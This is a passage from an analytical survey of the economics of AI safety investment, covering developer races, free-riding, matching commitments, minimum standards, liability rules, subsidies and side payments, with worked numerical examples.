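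They tested these claims by solving the model numerically for many combinations of assumptions, and they describe their findings as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. The claim about large subsidies also assumes a prize of fixed size. If a more capable or earlier system were worth more in itself, a developer without serious rivals would still have reason to hurry.

When either developer can cause the disaster, the payoffs imply that the risk from the unsubsidised developer must also disappear. That developer gives up on performance, so its risk can disappear if weaker systems are easier to make safe. If performance did not affect how hard safety was to achieve, the unsubsidised developer would buy only an ordinary amount of safety, and its own risk would remain however safe the other became.

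When one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does, subsidising that more cautious developer may lead the rival to cut back on safety to keep up. Under many of the assumptions that Jensen and colleagues tried, the same subsidy improved safety more when it went to the less cautious developer, because the cautious one cut back less in response.

### More competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster.

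When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would lose its chance at the prize and still suffer from any disaster another firm caused. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they change the risk of disaster in opposite directions above and below the number of firms at which this behavior begins. Extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work.

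The school's model also predicts that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors will slow down too, which makes caution a strategic complement. The commitment has to be binding, because each firm would otherwise prefer to speed up again.

Gan gets similar results on competition from a model in which each lab chooses what share of its own computing power to devote to capability research. When two labs race, each devotes 11% and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% (the most the model allows) and 81%. Gan chose the model's settings to produce the three-lab figures, so these results illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real risk.

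The result for each lab depends on how danger grows with the number of labs. The figures above assume that the industry's total danger stays the same when more labs do the same research, so each lab accounts for a smaller part of it. If each new lab instead adds as much danger as each existing one, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

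### Racing, pacing or both

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down without an enforceable agreement. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, is possible only when at least one firm's capability exceeds the level safety research has reached.

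In one of their examples, safety advances at half of full speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of 0.5 · (2 - 1) = 0.5. If only one slows, it gives up 0.5 · 2 = 1, because its rival keeps advancing. These two numbers separate the possible outcomes:

| Rate of disaster when racing | Equilibrium behaviour |
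|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects |
| Above 1 | Both can keep pace with safety, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

(The disaster rate in the model can rise as the firms get further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

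In the middle range, restraint is a strategic complement: each firm does best to slow down if it expects its rival to, and to race otherwise. Because the danger depends on whichever firm is more capable, restraint resembles a weakest-link problem, and one firm's caution does little to reduce the danger if the other goes ahead. Both firms prefer that both slow down, but neither can bring this about simply by slowing down first.

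A firm that pauses can get some protection from its rival's fear of disaster, because the rival alone then determines how far capability runs ahead of safety and has its own profits to protect. Fudenberg and Koh use this idea to derive a minimum payoff each firm can secure, and from that an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any date. The limit holds if safety advances at more than half of full speed and the firms care enough about early profits.

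Like a free-rider, the paused firm depends on its rival's self-interest, but it does more for safety, not less. It also needs the rival to fear the disaster enough. When the danger is low and the firms give little weight to the future, racing is the only outcome, whatever threats or promises they make.

Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier in this model because the firms give up less growth by waiting. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the lower dividing line would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper one from 1 to 0.5. At a constant disaster rate of 0.4, two firms that could previously only race could then sustain a slower pace.

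In Gan's model, by contrast, safety research reduces the danger at every level of capability, so the labs can go faster at the same risk. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept doing the same amount of capability research, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research's share of computing power from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the gain. This is closer to risk compensation than to free-riding on another lab, since every lab is responding to its own improved safety as well as its rivals'.

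In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can avoid the danger entirely by waiting for safety research to catch up, so faster research reduces what they lose by waiting. In Gan's model, some danger always remains, and labs weigh it against speed. It isn't clear which model is closer to real AI development, so a safety breakthrough could lead either to more restraint or to a faster race.

### When one developer slows down

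Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs slows down on its own. If it cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the level that would be best for the three labs jointly, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs cut to 0.06%, the risk would fall to 6%.

How rivals react to a smaller cut in one lab's speed depends on the size of the commercial prize. When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win. They then have a reason to slow down, because they would lose more in a catastrophe, but they may also have a reason to speed up, because a further lead may improve their chances by more than before. With N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N · (N - 2) times what each lab would keep without winning it. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but it has to be more than 3 times that amount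 with three labs and more than 8 times with four. One lab's slowdown is therefore less likely to lead the others to slow down as the number of labs grows.

These calculations hold each lab's safety spending fixed and let the lab choose only how much capability research to do. They show how rivals might respond to a slower competitor, but not to one that improved its safeguards without slowing down.

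### Warnings that speed up rivals

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can warn others. Defenders can then act, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, but competitors may conclude that the developer is ahead and hurry to catch up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this with two labs that would both suffer from an accident. A warning gives the rival a reason for caution because it proves that the danger is real. It also suggests that the lab that issued it has made progress, because more advanced projects find such dangers more often.

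The rival may speed up after some warnings, but only if news of the lab's progress outweighs news of the danger. Labs with a valuable lead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a compulsory one. The table gives Ding's example for two levels of benefit to the lab from issuing a warning. In both columns, most of the benefit comes from outside rewards, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

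| | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn when they find a danger | 18% | 33% |
| Less advanced labs that warn when they find a danger | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | -0.024 | +0.077 |

The larger reward produces more warnings but leaves the labs less safe than if nobody could issue any. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a lab whose only benefit is a lower chance of an accident would stay silent if it expected its warning to raise that chance. This result depends on the lab sharing in the harm from an accident, and it could fail if a warning protected the lab's own customers while the faster race endangered other people.

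In the example, letting labs warn defenders confidentially helps considerably. If labs can choose between a confidential report and a public warning, with the same outside reward as in the first column of the table, the share of public warnings that speed up the rival falls from 61% to 8%. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Confidential reports reach fewer defenders, but they let advanced labs report a danger without alerting a competitor.

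In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Its competitor OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work shortly afterwards. Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether the disclosure affected OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's programme had already been running since February, and Anthropic had published direct measurements of the model's abilities, so a rival didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the disclosure.

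### An experiment with a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online for a simple race in which each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared the points.

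Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback, which could wipe out a winner's earnings. The maximum risk, for a player who always chose Unsafe, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other two versions.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns. In their main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and a difference that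 large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if there were no real effect.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated relationship was reversed. The average pattern across the whole game doesn't distinguish between these cases, and players' earlier choices had also helped determine who was behind.

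Players in the game did match their opponent's lack of caution, as one would expect in a race. Apart from the final prize, they earned 1.4 points more in each round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the opponent did, so the round payoffs gave them no reason to match. But players in Potters and Suetens's experiment also tended to match their partners, even when they could earn more by doing the opposite. The matching in the race game could therefore come from the race for the prize, from reciprocity or from both.

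The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so players could not free-ride on an opponent's caution the way one river firm can on the other's embankment. A closer test for AI would combine a race with a disaster that could cost both players their earnings. It would also vary one player's safety effort independently of the other's choices.

### Which measures fit which pattern

Of a developer's safety measures, published research is the most likely to make rivals do less. If rivals would have funded the same work themselves, they may cut their own research by almost as much as the developer publishes, but they may also adopt methods that they wouldn't have developed.

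In Gan's model, if all labs immediately published their discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they do publish. A company that published alone would mainly help its rivals catch up.

Internal safeguards, such as testing a model before use or monitoring what it does, are more likely to be weak complements. They mostly reduce the danger from the developer's own systems, like each river firm's work on its own valve, and they give rivals little added reason to invest in safety when disasters are already unlikely. Competition could easily have a larger effect on rivals, since safeguards that slow a developer down also change its position in the race.

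Some safeguards protect against every developer's systems. For example, repairs to widely used software make an attack less likely to succeed, whichever company's model carries it out. These repairs can stop attacks that a company's own safeguards fail to prevent, so they act as substitutes for those safeguards. A developer that pays for such repairs gives its rivals a little less reason to control their own models, although everyone may still be safer.

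A developer that slows down can encourage rivals to do the same if they also fear a disaster and can see that it has really slowed. The effect is probably strongest between two leading companies and weaker when there are many. A company that is behind may use the slowdown to catch up. Delaying a public release is less convincing than slowing development, because a company can hold back a finished model while it trains a better one. Fudenberg and Koh find that longer delays between development and release make restraint harder to sustain, since a company can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

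## Arrangements that keep others from cutting back

A remedy for free-riding can make a neighbour's effort depend on a firm's own, forbid the firm to cut back, or change how much a flood or a unit of effort costs the firm. Each remedy needs someone who can observe every party's effort and someone who can enforce the arrangement. Meeting these two requirements is often harder than calculating the right numbers for the arrangement.

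### Matching

Suppose the first firm pledges to buy exactly as much embankment as the second. If the second buys x units, the total is 2x and its bill is

100 · exp(-2x) + x

The first firm now matches each unit the second firm buys, so the second firm stops buying when 200 · exp(-2x) = 1, at x = ½ · ln 200 = 2.65. Together they buy 5.30 units, which is the joint optimum. Each firm's total cost is 3.15, compared with 3.30 when they split 4.61 units evenly without a pledge.

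The pledge works because it commits the first firm to buy more as the second buys more, when it would otherwise buy less. The first firm would still gain by cutting back once the second had done its part, as it would after a simple promise to buy 2.65 units. The larger problem arises if the second firm buys nothing. The pledge then requires the first to buy nothing too and accept a flood that is sure to happen, at a cost of 100, when it could build the embankment alone for a total cost of 5.61. If the second firm expects the first to break the pledge and build alone, the second buys nothing and faces a cost of 1 instead of 3.15.

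A firm that can bind itself may prefer a different promise. Committing to buy nothing would reduce its cost to 1, but offering to add 0.20 units if the neighbour buys 5.10, and nothing otherwise, would reduce it to 0.70. The neighbour's cost would be 5.60 if it accepted and 5.61 if it refused. The total would again be 5.30, but the neighbour would pay for almost all of it. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, likewise find that two countries can reach an efficient outcome even if only one of them can commit.

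Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, originally proposed that both sides match each other's contributions, and predicted efficient provision without coercion when the parties are identical and fully informed. In the version that Boadway and colleagues analyse, each country first announces a matching rate, and then both decide how much to give. The first country adds m for each unit the second gives, and the second adds k for each unit the first gives. One more unit of the public good costs the first country 1/(1+k) if it gives directly and m/(1+m) if it matches the second country's gifts. Matching is cheaper as long as m · k is below 1, so both countries have reason to raise their rates until m · k = 1. Their prices for another unit, 1/(1+k) and 1/(1+m), then add up to 1. Each country gives until its own benefit from another unit equals its price, so their combined benefit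 equals the unit's full cost, which is the condition for the joint optimum.

Boadway and colleagues also describe a bad equilibrium in which the rates rise too far and nobody gives anything. They think it is reasonable to rule out this equilibrium because it depends on both countries expecting an unstable outcome.

One-sided matching can hurt the party whose gifts are matched. Take again the two parties with wealth of 100 who follow the 20% rule and give 11.1 each. If A starts adding 10 cents to every dollar B gives, B raises its gifts to 15.8, while A cuts its direct gifts to 5.8 and spends another 1.6 on matching. B gives 4.7 more, but the total rises only from 22.2 to 23.2, and B is worse off. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) finds that this kind of matching benefits the party offering it and harms the party whose gifts are matched, unless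 they add a commitment device. In the example, both would be better off if A promised to keep its direct gifts at 11.1.

When the parties stand to lose different amounts, one-for-one matching does not produce the joint optimum. If a flood would cost one firm 100 and the other 50, the joint optimum is ln 150 = 5.01 units. One-for-one matching produces 4.61 units if the larger firm matches the smaller, and 5.30 if the smaller matches the larger. The total reaches 5.01 if the larger firm adds two units for each one the smaller buys.

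The smaller firm would refuse such an agreement because its cost would rise from 0.50, when the larger firm builds everything, to 2.00. The larger firm's cost would fall from 5.61 to 4.01, so it could compensate the smaller one, but together they would gain only 0.09, which might not cover the legal fees. Matching can still work when parties differ, though. Tremblay and Song find that their results for countries that match each other's pollution cuts and trade emission quotas hold for any number of countries, even if their technologies and benefits from emissions differ.

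Guttman reports in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* that players' contributions tended to rise together, contrary to the standard theory of free-riding. This supports the idea that people will match, but players in Potters and Suetens's experiment also tended to follow their partners without any pledge, so it is hard to separate the effect of a matching rule from reciprocity.

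Both sides must be able to measure what they are matching. That is easy for payments into a shared fund and harder for hours of testing, since a company could relabel work it was going to do anyway. Two firms can ask a court to enforce a matching contract, but countries have no such authority above them. Boadway and colleagues cite countries' unkept promises on foreign aid and under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, as reasons not to assume that commitments will be kept.

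### Commitments that depend on what others do

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, each player commits to a reaction function, a plan that specifies its contribution for every combination of contributions by the others. Matching is one of many such plans. An outcome is possible only if it fits every player's plan. In equilibrium, one such outcome is at least as good for every player as any other that fits, and no player would gain by switching to a different plan.

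For public goods like the farmers' irrigation project, the paper recommends giving the average of what the others give, rounded down. Suppose each of the four farmers can give any whole number of dollars up to $10, and every dollar returns 80 cents to each of them. If all four adopt the rule, they can all give $10, and each gains $22. If one farmer insists on giving nothing, the other three each see an average of $6.67, so they drop to $6, then to $4, $2, $1 and finally nothing. The free-rider then gains nothing either.

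Rounding up would be more generous, but farmers could gain by cheating slightly. If one farmer gave $9, the others would stay at $10 and he would gain 20 cents. With rounding down, the others would also drop to $9, and he would lose $2.20.

The river firms have a harder problem, because conditional commitments make good outcomes possible but don't ensure them. With two players, the paper proves that commitments can support any outcome in which each does at least as well as it could guarantee for itself. A river firm can guarantee itself a cost of 5.61 by buying 4.61 units alone. Commitments can therefore support the joint optimum, at a cost of 3.15 each, but also an outcome in which each firm buys only 1.62 units, at a cost of 5.54 each and a flood risk of 3.9%, almost four times the risk without any commitments. With four or more players, every outcome, however bad, has some set of plans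 that supports it, so the paper adds further requirements to narrow the choice.

It considers requiring a plan to be safe, meaning that the plan never leaves the player worse off than the outcome the player could guarantee alone. Rounding down is safe for the farmers, who lose nothing by withdrawing because each would rather not pay anyway. A river firm that matches a neighbour's zero faces a certain flood, so to be safe it would have to buy 4.61 units whenever its neighbour bought none. The neighbour could then secure a cost of 1 by buying nothing, and so could the firm if its neighbour's plan were also safe. They can't both have a cost of 1, so no pair of safe plans is an equilibrium. When efforts are strategic substitutes and each party would protect itself if it had to, carrying out a threat to withdraw hurts the party that made it.

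The paper proposes solving the enforcement problem with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that nobody can change once it is running. Each player deposits the most it might have to pay. A coordinating program then collects the players' plans, finds an outcome that fits them all, spends the money and returns the rest. This would suit a joint fund for embankments. The program can pay the builder, but somebody the players trust still has to check that the embankment is sound. It would be less useful for care that a company takes inside its own plant, because a deposit can't buy that care.

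Parties can sometimes make their behaviour conditional on each other's without a contract if they keep watching each other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh study one version of such a slowdown, in which the leading firm moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The rival continues at full speed. Neither firm needs a court to enforce this, because each fears the disaster, but each must be able to see how far the other has got.

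### Minimum standards

A regulator can require a minimum level of safety effort from a firm. If the law required each river firm to buy 2.65 units, the firms would reach the joint optimum. But a minimum that applies to only one party, or only to the finished product, can create free-riding where there was none.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The developer moves first and brings the model to a safety level of g. The specialist then raises it to a final level of s. Suppose each unit of final safety earns revenue of 2, which they split equally under an agreement they made beforehand, and each one's cost is the square of what it adds:

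developer's payoff = s - g²

specialist's payoff = s - (s - g)²

Without regulation, the specialist earns 1 from each unit of safety it adds and stops at 0.5, where the next unit would cost 1. It adds 0.5 whatever the developer has done, so its effort is not a strategic substitute for the developer's. The developer also adds 0.5, which brings final safety to 1.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8, a level it already exceeds. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.8 units itself, at a cost of 0.64, and it still earns enough to stay in business. Doing nothing raises the developer's payoff from 0.75 to 0.80, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.8. The floor has created an offset of 1, since below it the specialist does one unit less for each unit the developer adds, and this lets the developer pass its work on to the specialist.

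| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 on specialist | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 on specialist | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on developer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on developer, 1.2 on specialist | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

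With these numbers, any floor on the specialist between 0.75 and 1 backfires. A floor of 1.2 makes the product safer, but the developer adds only enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game some floor just below the unregulated level always backfires if costs are quadratic and both parties get some of the revenue.

A second floor, on the developer, prevents it from doing nothing. Even a developer floor of 0.5, the amount it was adding anyway, would keep safety at 1 when the specialist's floor is 0.8. Higher floors on both companies can leave both better off, as the last row shows. They would have gained from agreeing to add 0.6 each, but once the developer had added its 0.6, the specialist would have preferred to add only 0.5. The law makes the agreement binding, which may help explain why companies sometimes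 ask for regulation.

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion about a similar supply chain. The firms that use the model cut their own safety work when its provider does more, but a floor on either side's safety work never reduces total safety. A floor for the firms changes nothing if it is below what they would choose anyway, and a higher one doesn't lead the provider to cut back.

Two assumptions account for the difference. In Tsoy's model, accidents cost the firms money and extra safety data have a constant price, so the firms aim for a fixed total, like the river firms. Suppose that total is equivalent to 1,000 data points. If the provider did nothing, the firms would collect the data themselves, so a floor of 800 would never force them to do more than they wanted. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so if the developer does nothing,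 the specialist ends up below the floor.

The other assumption concerns payment. Tsoy assumes that firms negotiate their fees after the provider has invested, and that they pay more for a model that saves them safety work. Laufer and colleagues assume that the developer receives a fixed share of revenue and bears none of the specialist's costs. Tsoy attributes the backfire to Laufer and colleagues' simplified cost curve and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

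Changing only the payment stops the floor from backfiring in the example. Suppose that, after the developer has invested, the specialist agrees to pay a lump sum that splits the remaining profit equally. The specialist now keeps all the revenue from each extra unit of safety and adds 1, the developer still adds 0.5, and safety is 1.5. Under a floor of 1.2, if the developer did nothing, the specialist would have to spend 1.44 on safety. That would leave a profit of 0.96, of which the developer would get 0.48. The developer gets 0.75 by adding 0.5, so it has no reason to stop. Whether a weak floor on AI applications would backfire therefore depends a good deal on whether developers' prices reflect what their customers have to spend to comply.

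Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and finds that very strict floors could drive the provider out of the market. In both models, the regulator can measure safety as a single number. Inspectors can measure the height of an embankment, but a floor on a general-purpose AI model requires testing something that other companies will later change.

### Liability

Courts can make a party pay for harm to others, which raises the loss L that it takes into account. This has little effect if the party expects to pay for only a small share of the harm. Suppose a single company's embankment protects a town that stands to lose 100. If the company expects to pay half of any damage, it buys ln 50 = 3.91 units. If it expects to pay a tenth, it buys 2.30, and if it expects to pay a hundredth, it buys none. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same argument about companies that check the work of their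 AI agents. Each company's checks produce tools and knowledge that help the others, but it pays the full cost of its own checks. As the share of the harm it bears falls towards zero, so does its checking.

Sharing damages among several parties weakens the incentive in the same way. Suppose the two river firms must each pay half of the 800 that households behind the embankment would lose in a flood. Each firm would then lose 500 in a flood, 400 in damages plus its own loss of 100, and together they buy ln 500 = 6.21 units. The flood risk is 0.2%, still twice the 0.1% that would be best for everyone.

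*The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) shows that parties can take too little care even when courts assign a larger share of liability to the less careful party, a common practice that seems fair and likely to encourage care. For example, two manufacturers each make one part of a product that harms consumers only if both parts are defective. The harm is 90. Care costs a manufacturer 16 and lowers the chance that its part is defective from two-thirds to one-third. The expected harm is 40 if neither takes care, 20 if one does and 10 if both do. One manufacturer should therefore take care, since that prevents 20 of expected harm at a cost of 16, but the other should not, since its care would prevent only 10 more.

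This example assumes strict liability, so the manufacturers pay for the harm however careful they were. The table shows one manufacturer's expected cost under two ways of dividing the damages.

| Division of damages | One's own choice | Other takes care | Other takes no care |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to defect risk | Care | 21.0 | 22.7 |
| In proportion to defect risk | No care | 13.3 | 20.0 |
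| All on the careless one, if only one is careless | Care | 21.0 | 16.0 |
| All on the careless one, if only one is careless | No care | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With proportional shares, each manufacturer pays less if it takes no care, whatever the other does, so neither takes care. A manufacturer that took care would reduce the expected harm by 20 but its own liability by only 13.3, and the other would get the rest of the benefit. If a manufacturer that is the only careless one must bear all the liability, each does best to take care when the other does not, and exactly one of them does. If they decide in turn, the first now prefers to take care, because it pays 16 instead of 20.

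The right way to divide the expected harm depends on the cost of care. If care costs 9, both manufacturers should take it, but under proportional shares a manufacturer whose partner is careful would pay 14 for being careful and only 13.3 for being careless. If the expected harm of 20 is instead divided so that a lone careless manufacturer pays 15 and the careful one pays 5, being careless costs more than the 14 for being careful.

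When one defective part is enough to cause harm, Guttel and Leshem find that proportional shares can lead both manufacturers to take too much care, as the factories on the lake could with their filters. Charging the careless manufacturer somewhat less than its proportional share corrects this. A court therefore has to know how the precautions combine as well as how careful each party was. The court may also find the result unfair, since the manufacturer is equally careless in both cases.

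A negligence rule avoids some of these calculations, because a party that takes the required care owes no damages. Suppose two parties can each take care at a cost of 20, harm would cost 100, and a court would make one of them pay 90% and the other 10% if both were negligent. The first takes care to avoid paying 90. The other would then be the only negligent party and owe the full 100, so it takes care too. Guttel and colleagues propose combining the two systems, so that negligent parties would pay first and everyone who caused the harm would share the damages only if nobody was negligent. Both the negligence rule and the combined rule depend on the court setting the right standard of care.

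The care that the law requires of people can also fall when somebody else protects them. Friehe and Langlais (2014), in *On the Political Economy of Public Safety Investments*, consider a law that compensates victims only if they took reasonable care. If public safety measures reduce the care that courts expect of victims, voters who are potential victims may choose too much public protection, because it saves them effort while somebody else pays for the accidents.

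A fine or an award of damages also has to be collected. If each river firm could pay the households only 100 before going bankrupt, it would have 200 at stake instead of 500, and the total would fall from 6.21 units to 5.30. A regulator could close the gap by requiring insurance or a deposit in advance.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence. Its "double liability rule" would make a developer liable for twice the loss, which removes the incentive to deploy a system when deployment is expected to leave the two worse off overall. The paper notes that no legal system would survive an existential catastrophe, so only collateral posted beforehand could be collected. Liability also doesn't reduce the prize for winning the race, so the paper proposes that the developers share the prize as well.

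After a smaller AI accident, it can be unclear whom to sue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists data suppliers, model developers, application builders, toolmakers and human supervisors among those who can prevent a failure, and argues that any party that would lose nothing from a failure will invest too little in preventing it. At present, a supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. The book argues that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided this liability among the parties.

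### Subsidies

A government can also make safety cheaper. If it pays half the cost of any embankment the river firms buy, each unit costs them 0.5, and they want a total of ln(100/0.5) = 5.30 units. This is the joint optimum, and the government spends 2.65 to reach it. If the government built the embankment itself, the firms would buy none and it would pay for all 5.30 units.

*Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) finds something similar for projects that succeed only if contributions reach a certain level. An outsider could achieve anything that direct funding would by matching the members' contributions instead, at the same cost or less. Direct funding replaces some of what members would have to contribute, whereas with matching the outsider pays only if they contribute.

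The subsidy has to go to a party whose effort determines the total. When the river firms stand to lose 100 and 50, paying 40% of the smaller firm's costs changes nothing, because it still wants less embankment than the larger firm has already built. The same subsidy for the larger firm raises the total from 4.61 to 5.12 units. Tsoy reaches a similar result for AI models. Subsidising the firms that use a model raises total safety if they are still doing safety work, but if they have stopped, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

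The government needs to check that it is paying for safety and not for other work the firm has relabelled as safety. When safety and speed use the same resources, such as computing power in an AI race, a safety subsidy may pay for more speed.

### Paying for a neighbour's safety

A firm can gain by paying its neighbour to take more precautions if the neighbour's next precaution costs less than its own. Suppose costs are quadratic and two firms stand to lose 100 and 50 in a flood. When each chooses separately, they supply 2.47 and 1.23 units of precaution, and the larger firm's next unit costs about twice as much as the smaller firm's. The joint optimum is 2.13 units each. Before any payment, moving to it would save the larger firm 1.83 and cost the smaller one 0.98. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, and the flood risk would fall from 2.5% to 1.4%.

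The contract must bind both the firm that pays and the firm that does the extra work, because once the smaller firm had supplied 2.13 units, the larger one would prefer to cut its own effort to 1.86. Both firms must therefore be able to inspect the whole embankment, and a court must be able to enforce the payment and both firms' shares of the work.

A firm can also use a promise of payment against the firm it promises to pay. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe an earlier result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that such promises can make things worse even when everyone keeps them. In the best-shot case, suppose each firm can build a 4.61-unit wall or none, and the first firm promises to pay the second 100 if the first builds and the second does not. The first firm would then rather be flooded, at a cost of 100, than build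 alone, at a cost of 105.61. The second firm knows this and has to build, so the first gets the wall without paying anything. If both firms made the same promise at once, neither would build and the flood would be certain.

Geffner and colleagues propose letting the parties commit a little at a time. In each round, everyone may promise a small, capped payment for particular outcomes, and another round follows only if all agree. If anyone refuses, the parties act on the promises made so far. In one of their examples, one player would gain 10 from cooperation and the other would lose 3, so without payments they both get nothing. The first player promises 1 more in each of six rounds, so cooperation then gives the first player 4 and the second 3. A player who tried to exploit the process could change the game by at most 1 before the other stopped, and both would go back to getting nothing.

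Apart from some special cases, this procedure can provably reach any outcome that maximizes the combined payoff and leaves everyone better off than in the starting equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee that the players will find such an outcome or agree on how to divide the gain. The promises must also be public and binding from the first round, which is easier for two firms under a shared legal system to arrange than for two rival states.
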